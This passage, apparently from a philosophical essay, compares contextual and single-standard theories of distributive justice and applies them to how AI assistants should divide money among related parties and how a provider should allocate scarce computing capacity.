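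Unmet need can also be measured in more than one way. Suppose three people need 150, 250 and 500 units, but only 600 are available. An assistant that equalized the shortfall in units would leave each person 100 short, giving them 50, 150 and 400. An assistant that equalized the proportion of need met would meet two thirds of each person's need, giving them 100, about 167 and about 333.

Weidinger and colleagues faced a version of this problem in study 3, where participants harvested trees themselves. A participant with a dense field could play badly, finish with the smallest harvest and consider herself the worst-off. The assistant would still not help her, because it measured disadvantage by people's fields, not their harvests. The harvests of 421 participants did not fit the order that their fields predicted, so the researchers left them out of the analysis of whether people stood by their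 choices.

A supporter of a single standard therefore has to justify a measure too. She could let people behind the veil choose it. But if they would choose unmet need for families and share received for citizens, she has conceded most of what the contextualist wanted. If she fixes one measure for every case, she has to defend its results where they look worst. Dividing by unmet need, for instance, gives Ana 150 units from a business in which she produced half the value.

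### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, a researcher at Google, develop the idea that the principles should be chosen through fair processes. They reject two common views, that AI should align with human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many domains and affects several parties. If Ana asks an assistant to get her the largest share, alignment with her intentions favours her over Ben and Cleo. An assistant could also propose either 150 or 450 units for Ana while being honest and trying to help.

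Gabriel and Keeling's second criticism concerns justification. People affected by an AI system are owed reasons for how it operates, and people with different beliefs must be able to accept those reasons. Gabriel and Keeling argue that principles produced by fair processes meet this standard, and so are the right target for alignment. On this view, a system that does exactly what its user intends can still be misaligned, because it may treat someone else's claim unfairly. They also say that these processes would produce principles sensitive to context. In an earlier abstract they promised a complete set of such principles, while in the 2025 one they promise a "fuller" set than rival accounts give. The weaker wording seems wise, since no process is likely to foresee every division that people will ask about.

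A fair process still requires a decision about what gives someone a claim. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, adopts the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This means dividing by need if claims come from need, or by desert if they come from contribution. Proportionality does not settle which basis for claims is right, and Miller chooses between them by looking at the relationship between the people involved.

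The account is best understood as a single standard because it applies the same test of fair process wherever people use the system, though the principles that pass can differ from case to case. A fair process might well choose distribution by need within families and by desert within firms. The account would then, like Scanlon's theory, agree with Miller about what to do, but for different reasons.

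The two views would lead to different recommendations only if a fair process rejected one of Miller's pairings. Suppose people who deliberate fairly decide that an assistant should propose equal shares to all siblings, because they don't want a machine to judge whose needs matter more. Gabriel and Keeling would have reason to call an assistant aligned if it follows this rule. Miller could reply that the assistant gives siblings unjust advice. He could also accept the rule for machines, because a machine that judges needs badly should not try, and still hold that the siblings themselves ought to divide by need.

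"Context" here also covers more than relationships. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise proposes deriving principles from fair social deliberation, and allows them to vary somewhat with the practice and with local customs. A fair process could therefore produce principles that vary by community, a kind of variation Miller mostly rejects.

### Approximating the agreements people would reach

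Fair deliberation is slow, and an assistant may have to answer in seconds. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) addressed a similar problem in human moral thinking in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism, in their sense, is the view that people can work out what to do by asking what everyone affected would agree to under ideal conditions. They proposed that people use shortcuts to approximate that agreement, because working it out in full takes too long, and that they put in more effort when more is at stake.

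Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel (2025), apply the theory to AI in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Their system has several methods for estimating what people would agree to. The one that uses the fewest resources is applying a rule saved from earlier agreements. Simulating a negotiation between the people affected, using a model of what each of them wants, takes more. In novel cases with many parties, the system may have to ask the people themselves. It should pick the method that best balances the quality of the expected agreement against the resources needed to find it.

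One way to define the ideal agreement, they suggest, is the Nash bargaining solution. For N people, it is the arrangement x that maximises

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x),

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo would get nothing without an agreement and that a unit of money is always worth the same to them. The product is then largest at 300 each. Now suppose Ana could have made 300 units on her own, Ben 150 and Cleo nothing. The solution covers those amounts first and splits the remaining 450 equally, so they get 450, 300 and 150, which is exactly the division by desert. If instead nobody has an outside option, and money is worth nothing to a person once her needs are met, the solution is 150, 250 and 500.

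This formula can also reproduce all three divisions, depending on what people could get elsewhere and how their gains are measured. Relying on their alternatives is troubling. In the second case, Ana gets more because she could leave, and Cleo gets less because she has no alternative. Such a formula suits business partners much better than siblings.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar raise a related objection in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, one of 27 commentaries on the original theory. They argue that the theory conflates contractarianism, which they link to strategic self-interest, with contractualism, which relies on standards of fairness and justification. They also argue that it cannot explain moral judgements between unequal parties without standards of fairness. In another commentary, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin propose a modified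 version centred on impartial deliberation. This would presumably stop Ana from using her stronger position, but it reopens the question of which principles impartial people would choose. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues used the commentaries to revise the theory and clarify its limits.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues also tested four language models on 240 cases they wrote, in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a common rule, for example by opening a protected file on a shared drive when its owner cannot be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models prompted to follow rules were accurate on the easy cases but much less so on the hard ones. Models prompted to simulate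 bargaining were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models prompted to choose a method first kept most of that accuracy while producing less text.

This shows that a prompt can change how much effort a model puts into a moral problem. It gives less support to contractualism, because the researchers defined the correct answers as those a successful bargain would produce and then told some of the models to look for such a bargain. The cases also mostly test when to break a rule for everyone's benefit. Dividing 900 units is harder, since every unit Cleo gains comes from Ana or Ben.

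Relationships can matter at several points in this theory. Siblings might agree to give each other's welfare more weight than business partners would, and "divide by need among siblings" could be one of the saved rules. The system would then follow Miller's pairings most of the time, but it would treat them as summaries of likely agreements and drop them when the people involved would agree to something else.

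### The case for one standard and the contextualist's replies

Equal treatment is perhaps the most natural argument for a single standard. If millions of people use the same assistant, two people with the same needs and contributions should get the same advice. A contextualist can agree that like cases deserve like treatment but deny that cases are alike when the relationships differ, because siblings owe each other things that business partners do not. Her rule is also impartial, since it treats all siblings the same. But it can treat people unequally in practice if the system recognises some relationships better than others. An assistant that recognises limited companies well but informal household businesses badly, for example, would give worse advice to people in household businesses.

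Supporters of one standard also say that it makes a system predictable, so that people can plan around it. But a single principle may predict little. The worst-off principle, for example, supports three different divisions until somebody chooses a measure. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues more generally that principles rarely settle how to apply them. He cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial part of the data on which responses people prefer. Three well-specified pairings may therefore be easier to predict than one vague principle, but not when people disagree about what their relationship is.

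A stronger reason for a single standard is that citizens can debate one published principle more easily than a long list of exceptions. Gabriel argued in 2022 that AI systems in some settings must meet a standard of public justification. If the standard varied, a company could justify a convenient decision by appealing vaguely to context. But publishing a principle does not show how people apply it in training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that human annotators in two datasets, who judged which of two responses was better, implicitly ranked principles that conflicted. Current methods leave this discretion largely unexamined, so a company can appear to follow its principles when nobody has checked whether it does.

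A contextualist can also publish which principle she pairs with each relationship, and why. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes holding AI to the conditions that make unelected officials' decisions acceptable, which are indirect democratic oversight and reasonable justifications that people can contest. Those conditions do not require a single principle. If an AI tells Cleo, "You are business partners, so I divided the money by contribution," she can challenge that reason, for example by pointing out that the three partners are also siblings. Still, the longer the list of relationships and exceptions, the more work it takes to check that the system applies them consistently.

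The last argument for a single standard is that it can resist bad local norms. If a community believes that daughters should inherit nothing, an assistant that follows local opinion will help to disinherit them, while one that follows a global standard can object. This is an objection to principles that vary by community, but not to Miller's view that siblings everywhere should share by need. A contextualist can also accept a minimum standard, such as basic human rights, that no local or relational principle may override. That minimum can protect the daughters without deciding how the siblings should divide the rest.

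A single standard also protects against bad norms only if the people who choose it don't share those norms. Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people accepted serious injustices in the past and may be making similar mistakes now. If one society adopts a bad principle, others can still criticise it and show that alternatives work. An error in a standard that governs AI systems everywhere would be harder to notice, because fewer places would be doing things differently.

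## Deciding which relationship governs a case

A contextualist has to know how Ana, Ben and Cleo are related before she can say how they should divide their 900 units. In each earlier example they had only one relationship, as siblings, business partners or fellow citizens. Suppose instead that they are siblings who run a shop together. Cleo, who contributed a sixth of the value and needs 500 units, says they are primarily a family and should divide the units by need. Ana, who contributed half and needs 150, says they are primarily business partners and should divide them by contribution. Cleo would get 500 units if they divided by need, but only 150 if they divided by contribution.

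Buckley thinks disputes like this are a basic problem for Miller, who claims that principles will not generally clash once people have specified the context properly. If Ana and Cleo each describe the context in a way that supports their own principle, they have only moved their disagreement from principles to descriptions. Buckley gives the example of global poverty. If one person defends a response by saying that rich and poor countries stand in context A, and another defends a different response by saying that they stand in context B, neither has given the other a reason to change her mind.

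Miller suggests that people often disagree about justice because they are unsure how to understand the context. In an unfamiliar situation they reason by analogy, and sometimes they pick the wrong one. Three housemates might argue about a heating bill, for example, because one is thinking of a family and another of a hotel. A contextual theory can help by making explicit which principle fits which context, and nobody has to give up a principle they already hold. This narrows the dispute, since the housemates may well agree that families should divide by need and firms by desert. But anyone who says the housemates picked the wrong analogy needs a way to tell which resemblances between cases matter.

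Lægaard (2019), in *Contextualism in normative political theory and the problem of critical distance*, finds a similar gap in another version of contextualism, defended by Tariq Modood and Simon Thompson, who draw a general principle from the norms of several societies and revise it with each new society they examine. Lægaard argues that they need a further criterion for deciding whether a principle drawn from some contexts applies to a new one. His example is Italy's requirement that state schools display crucifixes. The requirement would violate a principle of civic equality that separates citizenship from religion, but the Italian government argued that Christian symbols can be part of Italian civic identity. One could then revise the principle, criticise the Italian norm, or conclude that the principle does not apply in Italy. A theorist who defers to the norm because it is established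 in Italy can no longer criticise it. Lægaard concludes that the criterion has to come from outside contextualism. Miller's pairings do not depend on national norms in this way, but he still needs a criterion for deciding whether housemates are enough like a family.

### Justifying the boundaries between contexts

Buckley thinks Miller's view is best understood as what the philosopher Thomas Pogge calls critical contextualism. On this view, different basic principles apply in different contexts, but the contextualist must justify both where she draws the lines between contexts and which principle she assigns to each. Pogge contrasts it with "monistic universalism", which applies one basic principle everywhere, and with "dogmatic contextualism", which presumably takes the lines for granted.

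Pogge (2002) writes in *Moral universalism and global economic justice* that most citizens of developed countries would insist that any national economy be under democratic control and prevent life-threatening poverty as far as is reasonably possible, but are unwilling to apply the same standard to the global economy. This double standard plainly needs a defence. Saying that the national and global economies are different contexts does not provide one, because people who are poor as a result of the double standard can still ask why the difference justifies it.

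Buckley sees two obstacles to using facts to justify which relationship governs a case. First, experts may disagree about the facts. Independent courts and dependable property rights seem to help countries grow, but it is unclear whether this effect depends on the global economy. Someone who thinks that poverty has domestic causes will see rich countries as possible donors, while someone who blames global rules will see them as members of an unfair scheme. More research might settle that disagreement. Second, people can agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Ana and Cleo may agree that they grew up together, signed a partnership agreement and have lent each other money without interest. These facts do not determine how much weight each should get, and if Ana cites another fact to settle the matter, Cleo can ask how much weight that one should get.

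Buckley thinks Miller's reliance on what people already believe does not solve this, because present beliefs are a poor guide to what people could come to accept. Before 1865, slaveholders in the American South would not willingly have accepted abolition, but this reflected their society at the time and set no permanent limit on what justice could require. The theorist therefore needs moral principles to decide which facts about a relationship to treat as fixed and which as open to change, so she cannot get all her principles from the facts.

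Axel Honneth makes the related charge that nobody can describe a practice such as family life without using its norms of justice. If he is right, to call a group "a solidaristic community" is partly to say that its members ought to share by need, so the description cannot be an independent reason for them to do so. In his exchange with Baderin and colleagues, Miller replies that a full description of such a group does include some norms, such as the concern that members expect from one another, but need not include principles of justice.

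This reply seems right about what the words mean, but the best evidence that Ana, Ben and Cleo are concerned for one another may still be that they have shared by need in the past. Miller allows that a group's way of dividing things can be a sign of what kind of group it is, but one of his own examples illustrates that the sign is unreliable. Two acquaintances split a restaurant bill equally because it isn't worth the trouble to work out who owes what, while a couple may do so because it is part of what being equals means to them. An observer would see the same division in both cases. Miller also thinks that the principle people use helps to shape their relationship, so siblings who keep strict accounts for years may end up as little more than business partners.

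### Buckley's three questions

Buckley tries to improve on Miller's account by sorting contexts according to how people's claims arise. He takes three contexts from the literature on global justice and uses three yes-or-no questions to tell them apart.

| Context | Did the recipients produce the goods together? | Do the parties share a structure that affects who gets what? | Must someone assess each party's holdings? |
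|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative | No | No | Yes |
| Pure procedural | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transitive | No | Yes | Yes |

In an allocative context, the goods already exist, the recipients did not make them, and no common institutions connect recipients with donors. The rules set one criterion for receiving a resource, such as need, and another for having to supply it, such as ability to pay. Rawls's duty of assistance has this form. It requires a "well-ordered" society (very roughly, a stable and decent one) to help a society that fails to be well-ordered only because it lacks the necessary people, materials, technology or institutions.

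In a pure procedural context, people produce goods by cooperating within shared institutions. Public rules must govern the cooperation, and anyone who acts within those rules is entitled to whatever results. Buckley's example is a market economy based on private property, as long as nobody redistributes the proceeds afterwards according to people's personal characteristics.

A transitive context arises when one group's activity harms another group that took no part in it. The structure they share may be natural, such as a river or the atmosphere. Under the rules, the first group may not push the second below a set level. If it does, the second is entitled to enough resources to get back to that level. Buckley cites a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged logging, farming and grazing along a 30-mile stretch of Washington state. After arbitration, Canada had to pay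 damages to the United States.

Buckley argues that a principle fits a context when it has the same form as the claims that arise there. If a business partner demands what the partnership agreement promised her, someone else's greater need does not answer her claim. Her claim comes from the agreement's rules, so only a principle about rules can address it. Buckley can therefore criticise an ill-fitting principle without relying on popular opinion.

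Buckley's main example is the Himalayan glaciers, which store fresh water in winter and release it gradually in the warmer months, supplying more than a billion people. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which expected melting to cause summer water shortages for a quarter of China's population and hundreds of millions of people in India. The affected countries would have to build water storage soon, and someone would have to pay for it.

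If the warming had natural causes, nobody would have produced the problem or imposed it on anyone else, so the context would be allocative. Wealthy countries might have to help because they can afford it, or people now living in the region might have to save for those who will live there later. If human activity causes the warming, as the panel argues, the context is transitive. Those who burn fossil fuels have harmed others through the atmosphere and owe them enough to make up the loss, perhaps through a global carbon tax. The money might go to the same reservoirs in both cases, but different people would pay it, for different reasons.

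The case suits Buckley's method well, because scientists can investigate the single factual question that separates the two contexts. The case is not entirely clear-cut, though, because China and India burn fossil fuels too, and Buckley says only that those who suffer had nothing to do with the pollution "at least until recently". Some of the emissions also come from factories that make goods for export, so the people who will lack water and the people who buy the goods cooperate in the activity that does the harm. This brings in the pure procedural context as well.

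### The combinations without a name

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers. Buckley names only three of them and says that his list is not exhaustive. Two of the other five may never occur, because it is hard to see how people could produce goods together without sharing any structure. The remaining three do seem to occur.

Sometimes the answer to every question is no, as when strangers find Miller's pot of gold and can share it equally without assessing what each of them already owns. In other cases, the answer is yes only to the question about a shared structure, as when a town holds a lottery for camping pitches that none of the entrants built.

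The third possibility is a yes to all three questions, which fits the siblings' shop. Ana, Ben and Cleo produced the 900 units together under a partnership agreement, and as siblings they have reason to check whether each has enough. Buckley has no category for this combination. It is not rare, since a welfare state has the same features. Citizens earn income under common rules, and then officials assess who has fallen below a minimum.

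One could add a fourth category, but the question about assessing holdings raises a deeper difficulty. Whether Ana, Ben and Cleo produced the goods together is a matter of fact, and so, more or less, is whether they share a structure. But whether anyone *must* assess what each of them has is partly a moral question. Cleo will say yes because they are siblings and she is short of money, while Ana will say no because they agreed on shares and kept to the agreement. To answer the question, one must first decide whether need matters in this case, which was the original dispute.

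Buckley's contexts also don't correspond to Miller's. In a pure procedural context people are entitled to whatever the rules give them, so if the partnership agreement promised equal shares, Ana, Ben and Cleo would get 300 units each. Miller pairs business with desert, which gives Ana 450. Buckley concedes that his method settles only the form of a principle. For example, "From each according to ability, to each according to need" and Rawls's duty of assistance are both allocative, and he can't use the method to choose between them, so two people who agree that a context is allocative may still disagree about who gets what. He doesn't think this defeats the method, because it helps explain why moral debates stay open, and because ruling out principles of the wrong form is still useful.

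### When two contexts apply at once

Two relationships may apply to the same case and have conflicting principles, even when every relationship has been described correctly. The priority problem is deciding which principle to follow. Miller calls multiple relationships a main source of conflicts over justice.

One of Miller's examples is an employee who could use his influence to get a relative a job. As a member of a family he has reason to help, but as a member of a firm he has reason to want the job to go to the best candidate. Survey respondents disagree about whether he may help. Miller thinks they all accept the same principle for each relationship but disagree about whether the family or the firm takes precedence. Luke Ulas's doubt about the survey evidence, in Baderin and colleagues, applies here, because we cannot tell from fixed-option questions whether respondents disagree about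 precedence or reject Miller's pairing of relationships with principles altogether.

Researchers could make some progress by also asking about simpler cases that involve only a family or only a firm. If people agreed about those and differed only about the employee, Miller's reading would look more plausible. A third possibility is that respondents who would let the employee help think loyalty to relatives sometimes outweighs justice. Similarly, Miller points out that people who object to giving out prizes in a classroom may still agree about which pupils deserve them.

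If the surveys did show a pure dispute about precedence, we would still have to decide who is right. Many people would say that the firm's principle should win, because the job is the firm's to give and the employee has influence only because he works there. That is a good reason, but it concerns who controls the good and in what role, and it doesn't follow from pairing families with need and firms with desert. Miller can draw on his broader 2007 statement, in which the principle also depends on who distributes the good, but then the relationship between the recipients no longer determines the principle alone.

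Buckley's main example is a conflict between fellow nationals and outsiders. Fellow nationals who cooperate under fair rules are entitled to what they earn, but their industry may also harm foreigners, who then have a claim to compensation. Rawls faced a similar conflict between generations. His difference principle requires economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off, and his just savings principle requires each generation to leave enough for later ones. Rawls gave the savings principle priority, so the difference principle operates only within its limits.

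The three siblings can face the same conflict on a small scale. Suppose waste from their shop poisons a stream where a neighbour, Dev, catches the fish he lives on, and compensating him would cost 200 units. If Dev's claim comes first, 700 units remain, and dividing them by desert gives Ana 350, Ben about 233 and Cleo about 117. If the partners' claims come first, they divide all 900 and Dev gets nothing.

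Buckley doubts that a contextualist can find a wider context that contains both relationships and has a principle of its own. "Resource allocation" covers both the partners and Dev, but a description that broad leaves out how their claims arose, which was supposed to determine the principle. Veit Bader, in *Global justice in complex moral worlds* (2008), agrees with Miller that global obligations are in serious tension with national ones. He finds it counter-intuitive to resolve the tension simply in favour of either global equality or fellow citizens.

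Another contextualist reply is to treat each overlap as its own context. Family businesses would then have their own principle, which might be neither need nor desert. This requires nothing from outside the theory, but the list of pairings between contexts and principles soon becomes long. Three relationships can occur in seven combinations, and ten in 1,023. Since Miller treats each pairing as primitive, each new one would have to rest on people's agreement about that particular combination, and Ana and Cleo already disagree about theirs.

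### Miller's floor

When national and global duties conflict, Miller starts with human rights. Buckley reports that Miller derives four priority rules from the duty to respect those rights. The first is not to infringe anyone's basic human rights, and under it everyone's rights count equally, whatever their nationality. For example, the government of a starving nation may not seize resources from another country if some people there would then have too little to eat. Respect for human rights is therefore a minimum standard that the principles for particular relationships must meet.

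In the siblings' case, if the poisoned stream leaves Dev short of food, the floor requires the partners to make up at least that shortage before they divide anything. If he can still live well without the fish, the floor does not settle what, if anything, they owe him for the harm they did. The floor also does little for Cleo against her partners, because Ana and Ben would not infringe her rights merely by keeping the shares they earned.

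Buckley finds the rule plausible but denies that it is a contextual answer. Miller grounds basic human rights in what human beings need, whatever their relationships. So when a conflict between contexts becomes serious enough, he settles it with a principle that belongs to no context. Buckley quotes Miller as accepting that contextualism alone may offer "no decisive argument" for putting one context first. Buckley then asks why we shouldn't suppose that the context-independent principles come first and justify all the others.

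That last step doesn't follow, because a principle can limit others without being their source. The duty to respect Dev's rights restricts how much the partners may divide, but it doesn't explain why partners should divide by desert or siblings by need. Miller can still treat his pairings of relationships with principles as basic while accepting a universal limit on them. He must give up the idea that contexts settle every question of distribution, but he seems willing to. In 2002 he defended contextualism against the charge that it offers no practical guidance when principles conflict. In *Justice for Earthlings* he says that a theory can guide people by making clear what choice they face, even without giving a definite answer.

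This modest guidance may be enough for an AI system that only advises. An assistant could show Ana, Ben and Cleo the divisions by need and by desert, explain which relationship each goes with, and let them choose. The same guidance is not enough for a system that allocates, because it has to produce one set of figures.

### Four ways to settle the conflict

There are at least four ways to reach one division from two conflicting principles. The table shows each applied to the siblings' shop, leaving out Dev. For the floor, 300 of the 500 units Cleo needs are assumed to pay for treatment she needs to avoid serious harm.

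| Way of settling the conflict | Ana | Ben | Cleo | What it needs from outside contextualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 300 units, then desert | 360 | 240 | 300 | A minimum that holds in every relationship |
| Equal weight to need and desert | 300 | 275 | 325 | A scale for comparing the principles |
| Family relationship dominates | 150 | 250 | 500 | A test of which relationship dominates |
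| Business relationship dominates | 450 | 300 | 150 | The same test |
| Fair procedure | Varies | Varies | Varies | A standard of fairness for procedures |

The floor in the table is stronger than Miller's first rule because it requires Ana and Ben to help Cleo, not only to avoid violating her rights. It adds only one universal principle, but someone who wants it has to defend it and say how it combines with desert. The table gives Cleo 300 units and divides the other 600 between Ana and Ben by contribution. One could instead set aside 300 for Cleo and divide the other 600 among all three by contribution, which would give Ana 300, Ben 200 and Cleo 400.

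Weighting the two principles always produces an answer. If need has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and desert has the rest, Cleo gets 150 + 350w units, so raising w by 0.1 gives her 35 more. But nothing in the siblings' family life or their partnership determines w, and Rawls criticised intuitionists, who balance principles case by case, for having no systematic way to assign weights. Buckley thinks that critical contextualism was meant to avoid such balancing, although Miller accepts balancing and says that people have to learn "the arts of weighing and compromise". Equal weights also bring the siblings close to 300 units each, so an outsider might think they had divided the money equally, as if they were merely fellow citizens.

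Looking for the dominant relationship is closest to the spirit of Miller's theory. In his reply to Baderin and colleagues, he says that the right principle depends on which type of relationship "predominantly obtains" in the group. One test is whether Ben could leave the shop for a better job without the others calling him disloyal. But he might be free to leave and still have a duty to help pay for Cleo's treatment, and then the test would show two relationships without showing which one dominates. A small change in the evidence could also move 350 units to or from Cleo, which is a lot to rest on a close judgement.

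If each relationship governed its own stage, the three would still have to rank them, because the one they acted on last would determine the result. Suppose they first divide the shop's income as partners, which gives Ana 450 units, Ben 300 and Cleo 150, and then help one another as siblings. Ana has 300 more than she needs, Ben has 50 more, and Cleo is 350 short. If Ana and Ben give Cleo what they don't need, the three end up with 150, 250 and 500, the same as if they had divided by need from the start. If they act as siblings first and then settle their accounts as partners, they end up with the division by desert, so they still need a reason for the order.

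A fair procedure leaves the decision to the people involved, or to what they would agree to under suitable conditions. Buckley favours a version of this in which contextualists adapt Rawls's constructivism. A constructivist designs a procedure for choosing principles and treats the principles it produces as the right ones. Rawls wrote that he would modify the procedure to fit each subject. Families and firms could still end up with different principles, which preserves much of what is attractive in contextualism, but one method would explain the differences. The approach would be universalist in the same way as Scanlon's theory.

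Buckley notes that critics of Rawls complain that the procedure already contains substantial moral ideas which nobody has justified. Ana and Cleo could reopen their dispute by disagreeing about those ideas. The procedure favours Cleo if they deliberate without knowing who contributed what, and it favours Ana if each may walk away with what she could have earned alone. They also have to decide who takes part. If only the three siblings do, Dev is left out, and they cannot justify that without first deciding what they owe to a neighbour whose stream they have poisoned.

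## Whether sharing an AI system creates a relationship of justice

Dev shares a stream with the siblings whose shop poisoned it. Two people who use the same AI system in different countries may share only that system, with no family, firm or state in common and no knowledge of each other. But when the provider runs short of computing power, what it uses to answer one of them is unavailable to the other.

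Suppose a provider based in a rich country can supply 1,000 units of computing an hour, and at peak hours its users in several countries ask for 1,800. Paying firms want 800 units, free users want 600 and public hospitals want 400. Half of the hospitals' demand is urgent, such as reading emergency scans when no radiologist is on duty. The other 200 units are for routine work, 100 of them in the provider's home country and 100 in poorer countries. If the provider serves the urgent work first, it has 800 units left to meet the remaining demand of 1,600. It could give all 800 to the firms, which have paid, or it could meet half of each group's remaining demand, which gives the firms 400 units, the free users 300 and the hospitals 100 for routine work.

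### AI in the basic structure

Rawls applied his theory only to a society's basic structure, which includes its constitution, property law, economy and family. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI now shapes this structure. Courts use AI systems in decisions about bail and parole, welfare offices in decisions about eligibility for support, and banks in decisions about loans.

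Gabriel relies on two reasons that Rawls gave for regulating the basic structure. One is background justice. Many separate bargains, each acceptable on its own, can leave some people so poor that they must take whatever terms the rich offer, so institutions have to keep correcting the distribution. AI systems that assess borrowers or claimants now affect how people's past choices limit their later ones, and they can increase inequality. The other is that the basic structure has a profound effect on people's life chances. A system that can end someone's food subsidy or deny her housing also has this effect.

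Gabriel concludes that egalitarian norms apply to AI in these institutions. A system used there needs a public justification and must meet all of Rawls's requirements, including the difference principle. A welfare system that leaves the poorest claimants slightly better off than before fails the difference principle if another design would have helped them more. Gabriel also thinks it is not enough to let companies innovate freely and then redistribute the proceeds, because money alone cannot make up for lost standing and self-respect.

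This argument is itself relational. The norms apply to AI systems because those systems help run institutions that citizens share. If public health care is one of those institutions, the norms govern how each country's hospitals treat that country's patients. They don't determine how the provider should divide capacity between hospitals at home and abroad. Gabriel is also tentative about AI outside the basic structure. He thinks search engines probably affect people deeply enough, but is unsure whether background justice depends on them. He holds that such systems must not undermine just institutions. That would bar the provider from corrupting an election, but it gives little guidance on how to divide capacity at peak hours.

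One could extend the argument by finding a basic structure that crosses borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought the world economy had one, because trade institutions allocate advantages and set rules. They concluded that the difference principle should apply to everyone in the world. Brian Barry replied that trade doesn't create duties of this kind. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric Europe, but we would hardly say that the Beaker Folk formed one cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. An AI provider that sells subscriptions abroad looks much like those traders, though less so if foreign hospitals and courts come to rely on its system.

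### A state in common

Thomas Nagel denies that people owe distributive justice to anyone outside their own state. In *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the Spanish translation of a 2005 essay, he starts from Hobbes's claim that justice requires a sovereign. A just economic order depends on large numbers of people following common rules. Even people who want to be fair cannot count on others to be fair unless a central authority makes and enforces the rules.

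A state also claims to act in its citizens' name, and it expects them to accept its laws as binding, not just obey them for fear of punishment. In Nagel's view this makes citizens responsible for what the laws do, so they can demand a justification for inequalities that come from things nobody chooses, such as sex, native talent or parents' wealth. No world government acts in everybody's name, so people cannot make the same demand across borders. Nagel still thinks the better-off must help people in extreme need. That humanitarian duty depends on how badly off someone is, while justice concerns how her position compares with other people's.

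The provider resembles a sovereign in that it sets rules centrally and can enforce them by closing accounts. But it doesn't claim to rule in its users' name, and Nagel does not think that voluntary contracts create duties of equality. On his view, the provider should presumably serve the 200 units of urgent hospital work for humanitarian reasons, and may then give the other 800 to the firms. If the home country's government required the provider to reserve 100 units for routine work at that country's hospitals, its citizens could ask it to justify the rule, but patients abroad could not call the rule unjust.

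Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel object that global bodies can coerce people too. No country can realistically leave the World Trade Organization, so in their view its rules bind the citizens of member states directly. A country whose hospitals can't run without one AI provider is in a similar position. Nagel can reply that coercion is not enough, because the provider still doesn't act in those citizens' name.

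Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, raises a stronger objection to his own expanded version of Nagel's argument. If arbitrary inequality is bad in itself, people who produce it through global trade have a reason to build institutions that would reduce it. If it is not bad in itself, it is hard to see why it becomes unjust once a state is responsible for it. Nagel could reply that the wrong lies in unequal treatment by someone who owes everyone involved equal concern, as a state does its citizens. A parent who gives one of her children twice as much as the other may wrong the second child, although the same difference between two unrelated children may wrong nobody.

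Another of Miklosi's arguments is harder to answer. States keep foreigners out by force, but they also claim a right to control their borders and expect foreigners to respect it. Miklosi infers that everyone in the world can demand a justification for the system of states that gives each state this right. The same reasoning applies to data centres. The country where a data centre is located can reserve capacity for its own hospitals only because the system of states lets it govern whatever is on its territory, and it expects patients abroad to accept that.

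### Goods that people provide together

Andrea Sangiovanni agrees that fellow citizens owe one another equality, but he bases this on what they do for one another rather than on coercion. By paying taxes and obeying the law, people enable the state to protect them from attack and to maintain a stable system of property. Everyone who earns and keeps an income relies on these goods, so those who sustain them owe one another a fair return, which Sangiovanni understands as egalitarian shares. International institutions can create similar duties, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these would cover only the public goods that those institutions produce.

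Sangiovanni also defends practice-dependence, the view that the right principles of justice depend on the practice they are meant to govern. Finding them requires interpreting what the practice is for and what its participants do for one another. This view is close to Miller's contextualism but doesn't sort every practice into one of three types.

A chatbot does not protect its users from attack or secure their property, so sharing one does not give them a claim to equality on this account. But they may still sustain the service together, and then what each contributes matters. The firms pay fees. If the provider trains its models on free users' conversations or on hospital records, free users and patients contribute too, and reciprocity supports giving them something back. The provider could do this by meeting half of each group's remaining demand. Free users have a much weaker claim if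 the provider does not use their data and offers free access only when it has spare capacity. The terms of use are evidence of what the service is for, but the provider wrote them, so how the service works in practice is also relevant.

Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, accepts for the sake of argument that reciprocity creates duties of equality, but rejects the factual claims Sangiovanni uses to confine those duties to the state. Heaney's objection is plausible, since states rely on one another to keep trade routes safe and to recognise property across borders. It would extend Sangiovanni's principle to more people without refuting it.

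People who cannot contribute are a more serious problem, because reciprocity gives Sangiovanni no direct reason to include them. *On the Quality of Relational Justice* (Carter 2025) contrasts the social contract tradition with care ethics. The care ethicist Eva Feder Kittay points out that nobody could grow up to cooperate with others without first receiving a great deal of care. If relationships of care also matter for justice, a hospital patient who has never paid tax or supplied data can have a claim because she depends on others.

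### Nations as separate contexts

Miller regards each nation as a context of its own, whose members owe one another more than they owe foreigners. Kime describes Miller's global standard as sufficiency, which means everyone should have enough, while stronger egalitarian principles apply only within nations. One argument for this is that nations should live with the results of their own decisions. Rawls, who also applied equality only within nations, thought that a nation's choices about saving, education and population largely determine how rich it becomes. On that view, making richer nations compensate poorer ones would fail to respect those choices.

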